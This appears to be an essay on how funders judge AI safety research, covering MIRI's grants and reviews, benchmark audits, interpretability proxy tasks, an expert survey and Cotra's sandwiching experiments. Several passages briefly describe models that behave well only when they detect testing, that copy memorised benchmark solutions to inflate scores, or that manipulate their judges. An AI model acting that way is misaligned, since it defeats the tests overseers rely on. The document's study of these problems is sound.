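| Paper | Good | Indifferent | Bad | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection* | 10% | 65% | 25% | Technically impressive |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
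| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Mostly unimpressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Little new; one reviewer found gaps in the proofs |

The gaps in the proofs surprised Soares, who had expected nobody to call that result incorrect. The reviewer suspected that the authors could repair the proofs with considerable effort, and MIRI published clarifications. Otherwise the reviews went much as Soares had predicted.

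MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, unless they had far more time to talk to its researchers. If that is true, a poor review is only weak evidence that MIRI had not made progress. Suppose 80% of reviewers would be unimpressed if MIRI had made progress, and 95% if it had not. A funder who started with a 50% estimate that MIRI had made progress should lower it only to 46% after one poor review.

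Soares's account of the process partly supports this warning. Halfway through, Dewey wrote down what he had understood of MIRI's thinking, and Soares found that many of the ideas hadn't come across. Soares blamed himself for not checking sooner. But Dewey had worked with MIRI before and had spent far more time on the subject than most reviewers could. One critic thought that if MIRI couldn't convince even him, the more likely explanation was that the research wasn't very good.

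Some of the disagreement was about what a good result would look like. One adviser's example was work on Q-learning, a method by which a system learns from experience how valuable different situations and actions are. Researchers had found that Q-learning consistently overestimates these values, and had devised a correction that improved modern systems' performance. Soares agreed that this research was useful, but thought the many people already working on machine learning would do it without MIRI's help. He wanted MIRI to work on questions that didn't suit existing methods. An expert in those methods could therefore be well qualified to check a proof but have little basis for judging whether the question was worth asking.

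All four advisers leaned towards machine learning, which made this problem worse. They had just written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* together, as MIRI (2016) mentioned in announcing the grant. That paper proposes an agenda for research on the safety of machine-learning systems, so MIRI's reviewers had written a competing programme. Another critic complained that Open Philanthropy had been less careful to find sceptics before making a grant to OpenAI, where Amodei and Christiano worked.

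But the alternatives weren't neutral either. The critic suggested several contributors to an online forum on agent foundations who hadn't worked for MIRI at the time of the review. Three of them had since joined it, and another, Vadim Kosoy, had written *Optimal Predictors*. People rarely spend years mastering a theory they consider useless, so those who know it best will tend to favour it. Christiano, as a former follower of MIRI's approach, may have been the closest to a fair judge. He had also thought about these problems longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic of them about MIRI's work.

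### The 2017 grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75m over three years, which MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) called by far its largest contribution to date. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by someone with an outstanding reputation in machine learning and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's work. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, but it was now more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

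If reviewers are usually unimpressed by good and bad work alike, a funder can learn a lot from an enthusiastic one. In the example above, real progress would impress 20% of reviewers and work that made none would impress only 5%, so one favourable review would raise the funder's estimate of the chance of real progress from 50% to 80%. But the funder has to count everyone who read the work. If nine other reviewers had been unimpressed by the same result, the estimate would fall to 46%. Open Philanthropy's explanation doesn't say how many people it consulted about logical induction.

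The new review gave some support to MIRI's complaint about the earlier ones. The 2016 reviewers had thought *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* were unimportant and work in these directions was unlikely to be productive. MIRI replied that the two papers had led directly to logical induction. Soares had found them interesting mainly as a pair, because the simple methods for respecting logical links and for learning from patterns turned out to be incompatible. Logical induction combined the advantages of both. If logical induction was as good as the new reviewer thought, the earlier reviewers had underrated the mathematical value of this work, though they could still be right that it wouldn't make AI safer.

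One sceptic bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment of MIRI's research wouldn't be more favourable. He conceded, and the winner had the money sent to MIRI.

A philosopher of science objected to how Open Philanthropy had made the decision. The grant was more than seven times the size of the first, but the public explanation was much shorter and relied mostly on one anonymous review. When she asked for the criteria, Open Philanthropy replied that it didn't have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. She also complained that no peer-reviewed journal had published *Logical Induction*. Another participant pointed out that parts of it had appeared at a respectable conference in 2017, and that computer scientists often value conference papers above journal articles.

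A defender of the grant argued that the long explanation from 2016 still applied and that the short one only had to cover what had changed. He also thought that a new field has no established experts to form a panel, and that committees tend to choose what they can defend in public. The philosopher replied that a new field still needs standards. She cited Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that continents move. He was too confident in the theory, but other scientists could have seen that it was worth pursuing despite its problems. Reviewers can likewise ask whether a proposal has a workable method without first deciding whether it is true.

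Her complaint about secrecy seems stronger than her complaint about publication. Open Philanthropy may have had good reason to trust the reviewer, but nobody else could tell whether the praise was for the mathematics or for its value to AI safety. The distinction mattered because the advisers' main doubts were about the work's value to AI safety.

Later grants depended even less on a new review of results. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $2.65m over two years on a committee's recommendation. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2020)* (2020) records a grant of $7.7m, sized by combining the committee members' judgements. The four grants total about $14.6m. From 2017 MIRI put most of its effort into its engineering programme, so the praise for logical induction had helped fund a different kind of work. A review of past results is a poor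 guide to how an organisation will use general support if it is about to change direction.

### The Lighthill report

A single reviewer can also help to reduce a field's funding. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which paid for much of British academic science, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view of AI. In his report, which the council published in 1973, he approved of using computers to automate particular tasks and to study the brain. He was much harsher about attempts to connect the two by building robots and general problem-solving programs. One of his main arguments was that the number of possibilities a program must consider grows explosively as a problem gets larger, so methods that succeed on toy problems fail on real ones.

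The council published replies alongside the report, including one from Donald Michie, who led work on robots at Edinburgh. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, argued in a separate rebuttal that Lighthill had overlooked the study of intelligence as a subject in its own right, and that AI researchers had known about the explosion of possibilities from the start. The council still cut its support, and British AI had little money outside a few universities until a large government programme began in 1983.

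Lighthill was right that the methods of his day wouldn't scale up. The later successes of AI don't show that the council should have kept funding those methods, because deep learning works quite differently. But he judged a whole line of research by what its existing techniques could do, and his report made it harder for British researchers to look for better ones. As an outsider he had no stake in the field, but he also lacked McCarthy's knowledge of which problems its researchers were already trying to solve.

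### Signs of progress in theory

A new definition can be progress if it turns a vague worry into a problem that people can work on. Yudkowsky, in comments that Soares reproduces, gave the example of an AI's off switch. People used to joke that holding the switch might be dangerous. Researchers then asked how to design an AI that gains nothing by preventing or causing its own shutdown. The first answer failed, but Yudkowsky counted it as progress because the next researcher could see what was wrong with it.

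He also thought difficult proofs were often a sign of confusion. He expected the ideas engineers eventually use to fit into about three paragraphs and to look obvious to anyone who hadn't spent years on the problem. He may be right, but trivial ideas look obvious too. A funder who accepts his view needs another way to tell useful ideas from trivial ones, such as checking whether competent people had already tried and failed to solve the problem.

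A precise definition can also describe the wrong thing. *Inductive Coherence* contains a condition on what a reasoner will eventually believe, given unlimited time. One adviser pointed out that a system could meet this condition and still be certain today of something false, as long as more computing would correct it. A system that never noticed some patterns might be safe if it was suitably unsure about them. Soares replied that he was using simple models to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning. That is a reasonable aim, but it means that meeting the definition is no evidence of safety.

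Impossibility results can save other researchers from wasting years on a method that can't work, but they depend on assumptions that may not hold for real systems. Soares wrote in a blog post that probability theory forces a reasoner to give every provable statement a probability of 0 or 1. An adviser objected that this is true only of distributions that already respect every logical link between statements. Soares agreed but added that a distribution that ignored those links altogether would be useless for reasoning about mathematics, which leaves the interesting question of which links to relax.

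The same difficulty arises with the limits that Löb's theorem sets on a system's trust in itself. One adviser doubted that these limits would trouble a system that judged its reliability from evidence, as people do. Soares largely agreed, since people manage to trust themselves most of the time. But he still thought it was important to learn which kinds of self-reference are reliable, because approximating a method that doesn't work probably won't work well. A funder who sees an impossibility theorem should ask whether anyone plans to build the kind of system it rules out.

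Adoption by other researchers is easier to observe. They have their own reasons to avoid useless ideas, so it is a good sign if they start to use a theorem. But researchers also follow fashion, and they may ignore a good idea because it doesn't fit any academic department. Soares thought that MIRI's questions were often an awkward fit for academia, which was part of his reason for having a separate institute. Citations don't always show adoption either, since someone may cite logical induction in a list of earlier work without needing any of its theorems.

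### Benchmark scores

A benchmark can be wrong in ways its scores don't reveal, as OpenAI found when it audited two popular programming tests. Progress on an engineered system can therefore be harder to judge than it looks, even when a funder has a score.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests AI models on bugs and feature requests that people had reported in open-source software. The model gets the description and the code as it stood before the repair, and must write a change. Its answer counts as correct only if the changed program passes tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of the problems turned out to be unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three experts check each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 for a new version called SWE-bench Verified.

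The new version still had serious faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4% had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct answer didn't need, such as a particular function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

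These percentages refer only to the 138 hard problems that the audit covered. It found 82 of them faulty, which is 16.4% of the full 500. If nobody could solve those 82 fairly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so progress would have appeared to stall even if the models had kept improving.

Other errors raised scores. The problems and their solutions were public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used one model to test whether three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized any of the tasks. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test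 with 731 public tasks.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also adopted the harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, for its public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the test as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. But in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a programmer who audited all of its cases judged 15% to 24% of them unsolvable.

OpenAI then examined the benchmark and withdrew its recommendation in July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers working separately, five to a task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that an incomplete repair could pass.

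The top score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks sound, so a model scoring 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Lax tests can explain part of the difference, but the engineers named them as the main fault in only 9.4% of tasks. Copying may explain some of the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

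The models probably did improve a great deal in those eight months, but the scores don't show by how much. Discovering this problem with the scores took a lot of expert work. Five engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks in the second audit, for a total of 1,430 reviews, and OpenAI had already paid for about 5,100 reviews to create SWE-bench Verified. A funder who pays for a new benchmark should expect to pay for checks like these too, including after the benchmark is in use.

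Disputes about errors in a benchmark are easier to settle than disputes about a theory. An engineer who thinks a test is unfair can write a correct program and show that it fails the test. MIRI's reviewers could similarly check a proof, but they had no such procedure for deciding whether logical uncertainty was an important problem.

### Proxy tasks for interpretability

Interpretability researchers have been debating whether they can check their own work in a similar way. Many originally hoped to reverse-engineer trained networks and explain in detail how those networks produce their behaviour. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from this ambition. It would work more directly on problems that matter for AGI safety and measure its progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task is one that researchers can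 test on today's models in place of a goal they can't yet measure.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a model that recognises when it is being tested and so might behave well only during tests. Researchers at Anthropic used steering on one of their Claude models, a simple technique that strengthens or weakens a chosen pattern in the network's internal signals while it runs. If the model starts to misbehave when they weaken the pattern associated with being tested, they have learned something that an ordinary test would have missed. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, points out that steering was more effective here than more complex methods. Without a concrete task to compare them on, researchers might have preferred the complex methods because they seemed to offer a deeper explanation.

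One reply, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the change but warns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people try to raise their scores on it. Researchers who compete on a proxy task may learn to do well at the task without getting closer to the goal behind it. On the programming benchmarks, for example, a model could raise its score by remembering or copying old repairs.

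*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a stronger objection, arguing that a team pursuing both understanding and a score will end up favoring the score. Its example is a type of tool that describes a network's internal signals in ordinary sentences. Such a tool might do well on a proxy task, but researchers can't trace which part of the signal led to the description, and the tool may invent thoughts that the network never had. The paper would prefer researchers to commit either to understanding the network or to improving the score. That seems too strict, because researchers can use a score to compare tools and still investigate why the best one works. But a funder does need to know whether a grant is paying for understanding or for a better score.

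A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defended ambitious research by arguing that it is almost impossible to know in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to explain the benefits of their theories before inventing them. A researcher who considered only plans likely to work within ten years might never attempt work like theirs.

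Nanda has reasons besides the difficulty of measuring progress. In his introduction to a podcast interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin says Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead, because he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Nanda doubts that anyone can make this discovery, so the comparison with Newton, which is about whether a discovery would be useful, doesn't address his objection.

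Newton's theory also had to pass tests long before it had many practical uses. Astronomers could use it to calculate where a comet would appear and then look for it there. Researchers who claim to understand part of a network could similarly test their explanation by predicting how that part will respond to unfamiliar inputs or what will happen when they alter it. A funder could have someone else choose the inputs after the researchers write down their explanation, which would make it harder to tailor the explanation to the test.

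## Estimating what more money would achieve

A field may have made slow progress because it had too little money, or because its researchers were stuck despite having enough. Funders can't always tell which from a review of past work, so they can't rely on one to estimate what another $10m would achieve. They usually make this estimate one application at a time. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a policy research group, published an attempt to make it for technical AI safety as a whole by asking researchers.

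### The 2025 survey

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, listed 105 areas of AI safety and security research, most of them about language models. They invited 515 researchers to take part between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 rated at least one area. About half of those who described their background were academics.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving an area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10bn of economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10m of additional money over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas for which at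 least three people had rated both statements.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
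| 4 | Monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 24 | Theoretical foundations for evaluation | 4.07 | 3.81 | 15.50 | 15–16 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| 53 | Decision theory | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 10 |
| 59 | Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| 68 | Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 2.67 | 3.33 | 8.89 | 3 |

Embedded agency is the study of how an agent can reason about a world that contains the agent itself, which AIXI can't do.

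O'Brien and colleagues concluded that the experts preferred practical evaluation to theory. That is broadly right, but the top area is partly theory. Its researchers try to formalise how new abilities appear as models grow, and a typical result is a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size and training. Respondents seem to have liked theory when they could see how it would be used. The mathematics of how training searches for good settings of a network came last, with 2.00 for importance and 2.33 for tractability.

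Some engineering work also scored low on tractability. Respondents rated controlling access to a model and hardening its interfaces 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. They rated securing the supply chain for AI hardware and software 4.57 for importance and 3.00 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues still recommended funding these areas, but through larger programmes lasting two to five years, because they judged $10m too little.

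For smaller and quicker grants, the summary page for IAPS's *Expert Survey* recommends tests for dangerous capabilities, tools for supervising AI systems, and work on monitoring several AI agents acting together. It describes these areas as underfunded relative to the risk. The ratings support this only indirectly, since nobody compared them with current spending. Five of the 31 respondents who favoured work on dangerous capabilities wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of money for top talent.

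The respondents were also rating the next $10m as of early 2025. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit about three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025, and it recently made a large grant to Epoch AI, which builds benchmarks. If the best evaluation projects now have enough money, another $10m will achieve less than the respondents expected.

### How much one rating matters

O'Brien and colleagues didn't publish individual ratings, but suppose one of the ten people who rated decision theory gave it a 1 for tractability. If that person had given it a 5 instead, its average tractability would have been 3.6, its score would have been 3.7 × 3.6 = 13.32, and it would have ranked about 43rd instead of 53rd.

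The top of the list is even less stable. Only three people rated the importance of forecasting new abilities, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, its average would have been 4.33 and its score 18.42, which would have put the area sixth.

A funder therefore shouldn't read much into a difference of five or ten places. The gap between decision theory and the top 15 is harder to explain by chance. The 15th area scored 17, and decision theory would have needed 14 more points from its ten raters to match it through tractability alone.

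Averages can also hide disagreement. Respondents disagreed most about verifiable AI architectures, the area closest to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. It came 45th, but ratings on both questions varied so much that some of the 12 raters must have thought it very promising and others close to hopeless. Ratings for agent monitoring varied much less. A funder willing to take risks would want to hear from the enthusiasts before relying on the average rating.

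The choice of respondents probably matters more than the arithmetic. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers whose papers they had picked as examples of each area, and asked them to rate subjects they knew. They also told respondents in the introduction that the survey was meant to guide funders. Most respondents were probably rating their own field or one close to it, and had some reason to be generous, but nobody can check this because the responses were anonymous. IAPS emphasizes that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, which is unsurprising because researchers seldom work on something they consider hopeless.

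No respondent rated the whole list, so the ranking compares ratings from different groups. The people who rated decision theory had chosen the survey's category for theoretical foundations, yet they gave it modest ratings. This could mean that even people drawn to the subject have doubts about it, or that theorists rate more strictly than people who design evaluations.

The survey dropped all four areas about systems other than language models because too few people rated them, so it is of very little help to a funder who doubts that today's methods will lead to AGI.

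### The two-year window

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of tractability puts slow work at a disadvantage. A team can build a useful benchmark in two years and know from the scores whether it is hard for models. Theory rarely produces results that quickly. MIRI published logical induction three years after it turned to agent foundations. A donor who had given it $10m in 2013 and looked for measurable advances two years later would have missed this result, which MIRI considered its best.

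If decision theory had the same tractability as the top area, 4.25, it would score about 15.7 and rise from 53rd to about 22nd. With the same tractability, the theoretical foundations of deep learning would rise only from 68th to about 56th, because the three people who rated its importance gave it an average of 2.67. So a funder who thinks the two-year test is unfair has more reason to reconsider decision theory than the theory of deep learning. But three ratings are a poor basis for dismissing the theory of deep learning, especially since Resolution and Timaeus hope that a better theory of training will lead to safer models.

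The size of the grant may also put theory at a disadvantage. An extra $5m a year is about three times what MIRI spent in 2015, and a small field may not have enough capable people to use it. Respondents had no way to record the view that the first $1m would help a great deal and the next $9m hardly at all.

Defenders of theory also object to the window because they think money can't compress the years that theoretical progress takes. They argue that each question only makes sense after someone has answered the one before. Yudkowsky gave an example in 2021. Researchers used an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid to determine how each unit in a neural network responded to its input, and it took them decades to adopt ReLU, a simpler function that gave better results. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves other inputs unchanged. Yudkowsky concluded that researchers wouldn't find an equally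 simple solution to alignment in time.

One reader replied that insights of this kind arrive partly by luck. If an insight takes 30 years on average but could come at any time, the chance of getting it within five years is 1 − e^(−5/30), or about 15%. If funding twice as many researchers doubled the rate of discovery, the chance would rise to about 28%.

Doubling the budget may not double the number of people who can do the work, and some steps take time however many people there are. Suppose a theory needs three results in a row, each of which takes at least two years because researchers have to understand the previous result before they know what to ask next. The whole theory will then take at least six years, no matter how much a funder spends.

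This is a good argument for starting early and paying steadily, but not for spending a lot. In this example, a small team with secure salaries for six years could finish the theory, while a team three times as large funded for two years could not. The example also shows why gaps in funding do disproportionate harm, as when Abram Demski had to look for a job after leaving MIRI. But if AGI arrives in four years, the same argument counts against funding the theory, and MIRI's leaders gave up on their own theory partly because they believed time was short.

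Work on systems also has to happen in a certain order. Researchers can't study how a model hides its aims until someone has trained a model that can hide them. But companies are training more capable models anyway, so safety funders don't have to pay for that training.

### Cotra's case for existing models

Several years before the survey, Ajeya Cotra argued in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) that experiments on existing models had more room for additional money and people than theory did. She worked at Open Philanthropy but was giving her own opinion.

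Cotra called a model narrowly superhuman if it could do better than some group of people at a particular task, even if it didn't yet. Her example was GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. It was trained on a vast amount of text about illness, so it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But it was trained to continue whatever text it received, and it tended to imitate a random internet user. Cotra wanted researchers to find out how to get the best advice the model could give, and how people who knew too little to give such advice themselves could tell that they had got it.

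She was interested in tasks with no automatic score. AlphaGo Zero plays Go far better than any person, but it learned from a clear signal of who won, so it gives researchers little practice in supervising a system whose work is hard to judge. Systems that write, code or give advice offer better practice. She also ruled out making the model larger, because the aim was to make better use of abilities it already had.

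Cotra called one of her proposed experiments "sandwiching", because the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. For example, researchers first train a model to write short programs, using feedback from expert software engineers. They then start over and try to train an equally good model using feedback from people who can't code. Other AI models may explain technical terms to these novices, or researchers may split the problem into parts that each person can judge. Researchers compare the result with the experts' version to see how close the novices have come. If the same kinds of help work across several subjects, researchers have some reason to hope they will still work when no human expert is good enough to check the model's output.

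OpenAI had already run a similar experiment in 2020, when a team led by Paul Christiano trained a model on people's judgements of its summaries of Reddit posts. The model's summaries were better than the ones the posters had written. The team had also trained a second model to predict the judges' ratings, and when they pushed the first model too hard to get high predicted ratings, its summaries became repetitive and sometimes offensive.

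Cotra gave several reasons to expect good returns. Funders and other researchers would find it easier to tell whether a paper was progress. Conceptual research seemed to need a rare kind of inspiration, while a good software engineer might retrain for these experiments in six to twelve months and work under someone more experienced. The number of possible projects would also grow with the AI industry. She thought the work could usefully make up a constant share of all machine-learning activity, perhaps 1% or 5%.

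*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* criticises Christiano's later, more mathematical research on the grounds that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, intuition and crude tricks, and it expects progress in alignment to come the same way. That account of deep learning is accurate, but people improving a model's abilities can usually see whether a trick has worked. An alignment trick may seem to work when it only makes the model look better to its supervisors.

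Cotra accepted a version of this objection. Her experiments weren't designed to catch a model that behaves well until people can no longer correct it. She expected milder cases to appear first, and thought experimenters would be well placed to study them. She also pointed out that most other alignment research didn't address the problem directly, and that some conceptual work did but it was unclear whether it would succeed.

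### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both theorists then at MIRI, commented on a draft and agreed to publish the exchange. They were more favourable than Cotra had expected. Yudkowsky liked the summarising experiment and said MIRI might pay for similar work if Open Philanthropy didn't.

GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge, and he would rather have paid people to find that knowledge inside the network and make the model use it than to train the model from outside until its answers improved. He had repeatedly told Open Philanthropy that he wished it were possible to spend a billion dollars on Chris Olah's interpretability research. Evidently, part of the difficulty was that nobody knew how to spend that much on it.

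Yudkowsky also questioned what a successful sandwiching experiment would prove. The method might work only while the model was too weak to understand and manipulate the people judging it, or only while conditions stayed close to those in training. He wanted researchers to list the conditions that had held during the experiment and might fail later. This seems reasonable, and requiring it would cost a funder almost nothing.

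Hubinger worried that a team trying to make GPT-3 give good medical advice would have to do a lot of work specific to medicine that taught it nothing about alignment. He preferred that researchers work directly on getting a model to answer honestly, so that they could try many techniques quickly. Cotra replied that people who heard the word "honesty" would correct mistakes that anyone could spot and neglect cases where the model knew more than its supervisors. Hubinger found this fairly persuasive, though he still expected a lot of useless product engineering. They agreed that the summarising experiment was a good example to follow, because the team had used summaries to study a general method rather than to build a product.

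They also disagreed about what would happen without a grant. Hubinger thought companies would probably develop the practical know-how anyway. Cotra agreed that they eventually would, but thought people worried about catastrophe could make it happen a couple of years sooner. She believed that, without Christiano, nobody would have published a comparable experiment for another year or so.

Hubinger's expectation has held up fairly well. Training on human feedback is now standard at AI companies, which need it to make their products useful. Philanthropic money for the basic technique would mostly have made it arrive sooner. Cotra predicted that companies would be less interested in the harder version, in which the supervisors have less knowledge than the model, because a company can hire experts instead. A funder who accepts her argument today should therefore fund the harder version.

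### The 2021 call for deep-learning projects

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems (abergal, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, 2021). It offered projects up to $1m each for up to two years, in four areas: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making AI truthful and honest.

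Yudkowsky had advised funders to describe a problem precisely and leave the method open, because in his experience 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work. The call more or less did this. Applicants wrote two to five pages on their plan, the result they hoped for, and how it would help prevent the failures that worried Open Philanthropy. Anyone could apply, but the call covered only scenarios in which advanced AI consists of large neural networks. Open Philanthropy welcomed new concepts in the section on truthful AI if they would help machine-learning research, but a proposal on decision theory for ideal agents would have had no obvious place.

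Grantees had to send a three-page report every six months. Open Philanthropy didn't plan to renew the grants, though it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for larger and longer ones. These terms suit a researcher running a series of experiments much better than they suit a mathematician who expects to spend the first year working out which question to ask.

Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) puts the total at $16.6m, after a correction in May 2025. The earlier figure, on Open Philanthropy's 2022 page of the same title, was $14.5m, with a slightly different list of recipients. The corrected list has 24 recipients, nearly all at universities, including eight for truthful AI, seven for human feedback and six for interpretability. Only two are for measuring and forecasting risks, although respondents to the 2025 survey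 ranked forecasting and tests for dangerous abilities highest. A funder therefore couldn't have inferred the 2025 priorities from the 2022 grants. The difference may be because few good people applied in 2022, or because the subject became more attractive as models improved.

The call showed that university researchers would take on alignment projects with deep learning systems if someone paid for them. To learn how much the $16.6m achieved, someone would have to estimate which of the projects would have happened without it.

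### Do funders reward what is easy to measure?

Cotra considered it an advantage that funders could easily evaluate experiments. John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argued that the field went wrong by favoring work that is easy to evaluate. He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

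Wentworth imagined two newcomers with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when it could fool every sensor people would use to check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate and gets some small results, which Wentworth thinks do nothing to solve the problems that matter. Bob feels he is making progress, his funders can see results, and he continues.

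A research portfolio can shift heavily toward experiments without anyone being foolish or dishonest, or deciding that experiments are better. Suppose a funder starts with equal numbers of experimental and theoretical projects, all equally valuable. In any year, 80% of the experimental projects and 30% of the theoretical ones have something to show. If the funder renews only those projects each year, 51% of the experimental projects will survive three rounds, but fewer than 3% of the theoretical ones will. The portfolio will then contain about 19 experimental projects for every theoretical one.

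The survey's definition of tractability has the same weakness because it refers to "measurable" advances. By that definition, respondents who expected real but unmeasurable progress should have given a low rating.

Wentworth also thought that researchers instinctively avoid a hard problem when they can't see where to start, and justify it afterwards. He blamed recruitment through student groups and suggested recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc. This is the weakest part of his case, because he can't know why other people chose their subjects, and he says he is assuming, not arguing, that most of the field works on the wrong things. One reviewer of the post complained that he was wrong about verifiable facts, including the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

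The same reviewer had a better answer to the main argument: much of what Wentworth calls looking under the streetlight is researchers rightly choosing tractable problems. If two problems matter equally and researchers can make progress on only one, they should work on that one. Wentworth allows that the easy problems may be the right ones. An organiser of a theory conference he had praised also declined to take his side, and defended research on debate as vitally important.

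However, a funder can mistake measurable results for evidence that a problem is tractable, or a lack of them for evidence that it isn't. Bob's results may be easy to count but lead nowhere. Alice may have learned something valuable, but if she leaves without reporting it, her funder can't distinguish her from someone who did nothing. The funder could ask her to write up why each approach failed, then ask another researcher on the same problem whether the write-up saved them time. This wouldn't show that the problem was soluble, but it would make the renewal decision depend less on who had the most visible results.

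Funders can also judge a subject by the fate of one organisation. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach like MIRI's was doomed. MIRI's experience is evidence about how hard the problem is, but it comes from one small group with its own methods and view of how much time was left.

### When AI does some of the research

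The estimates so far mostly assume that research takes about as much human work as it used to. AI is beginning to reduce that work, and it will lower the cost of some parts of research more than others.

Suppose a theory project costs $100,000, with $80,000 for proving theorems and $20,000 for choosing the definitions and working out what the theorems mean for real systems. If AI makes the proofs 95% cheaper, the total falls to $24,000. If the two amounts are swapped, it falls only to $81,000. Complexity theory applied to debate may be closer to the first case, and agent foundations to the second, since agent foundations researchers are often still looking for the right definitions.

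In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, and OpenAI warned that the other results could contain errors. A correct Lean proof establishes only the statement as written in Lean, so a person still has to check that it matches the intended one and decide whether it matters. At two days per manuscript, one mathematician would need more than six years of working days to review them all.

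The release is therefore good evidence that attempting proofs is becoming cheap, but weaker evidence about how much useful theory costs. The manuscripts are about mathematics, where people have spent centuries working out which questions are worth asking. Alignment theorists have far fewer questions they agree are worth asking, and so fewer to give to a model.

Experiments have a different mix of costs. If a project spends $50,000 on engineers' time and $50,000 on computing, and AI cuts the engineering cost by 90%, the total falls to $55,000. Researchers may then want to run many more experiments, which would raise the computing bill again. Sandwiching experiments also need human novices, because they test how well people can supervise a model.

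In August 2026, Anthropic described its automated alignment researchers, AI agents that work on alignment problems. People outside the company should repeat their results on other models and problems before a funder treats such agents as a cheaper way to buy alignment research. If the agents work towards a score, someone also has to check that they haven't found a way to raise it without solving the problem. This check takes skilled people, as OpenAI found with its programming benchmarks.

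Falling prices give funders a reason to delay some purchases. If the cost of routine proofs halves every year, $10m will buy twice as many next year, so waiting makes sense if the proofs will still be useful then. This reasoning doesn't apply to work that AI can't yet speed up, such as finding good definitions or training people to judge the results. A funder who expects cheap proofs in 2028 should pay theorists now to decide what to prove.

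## Weighing the danger that the funded work adds

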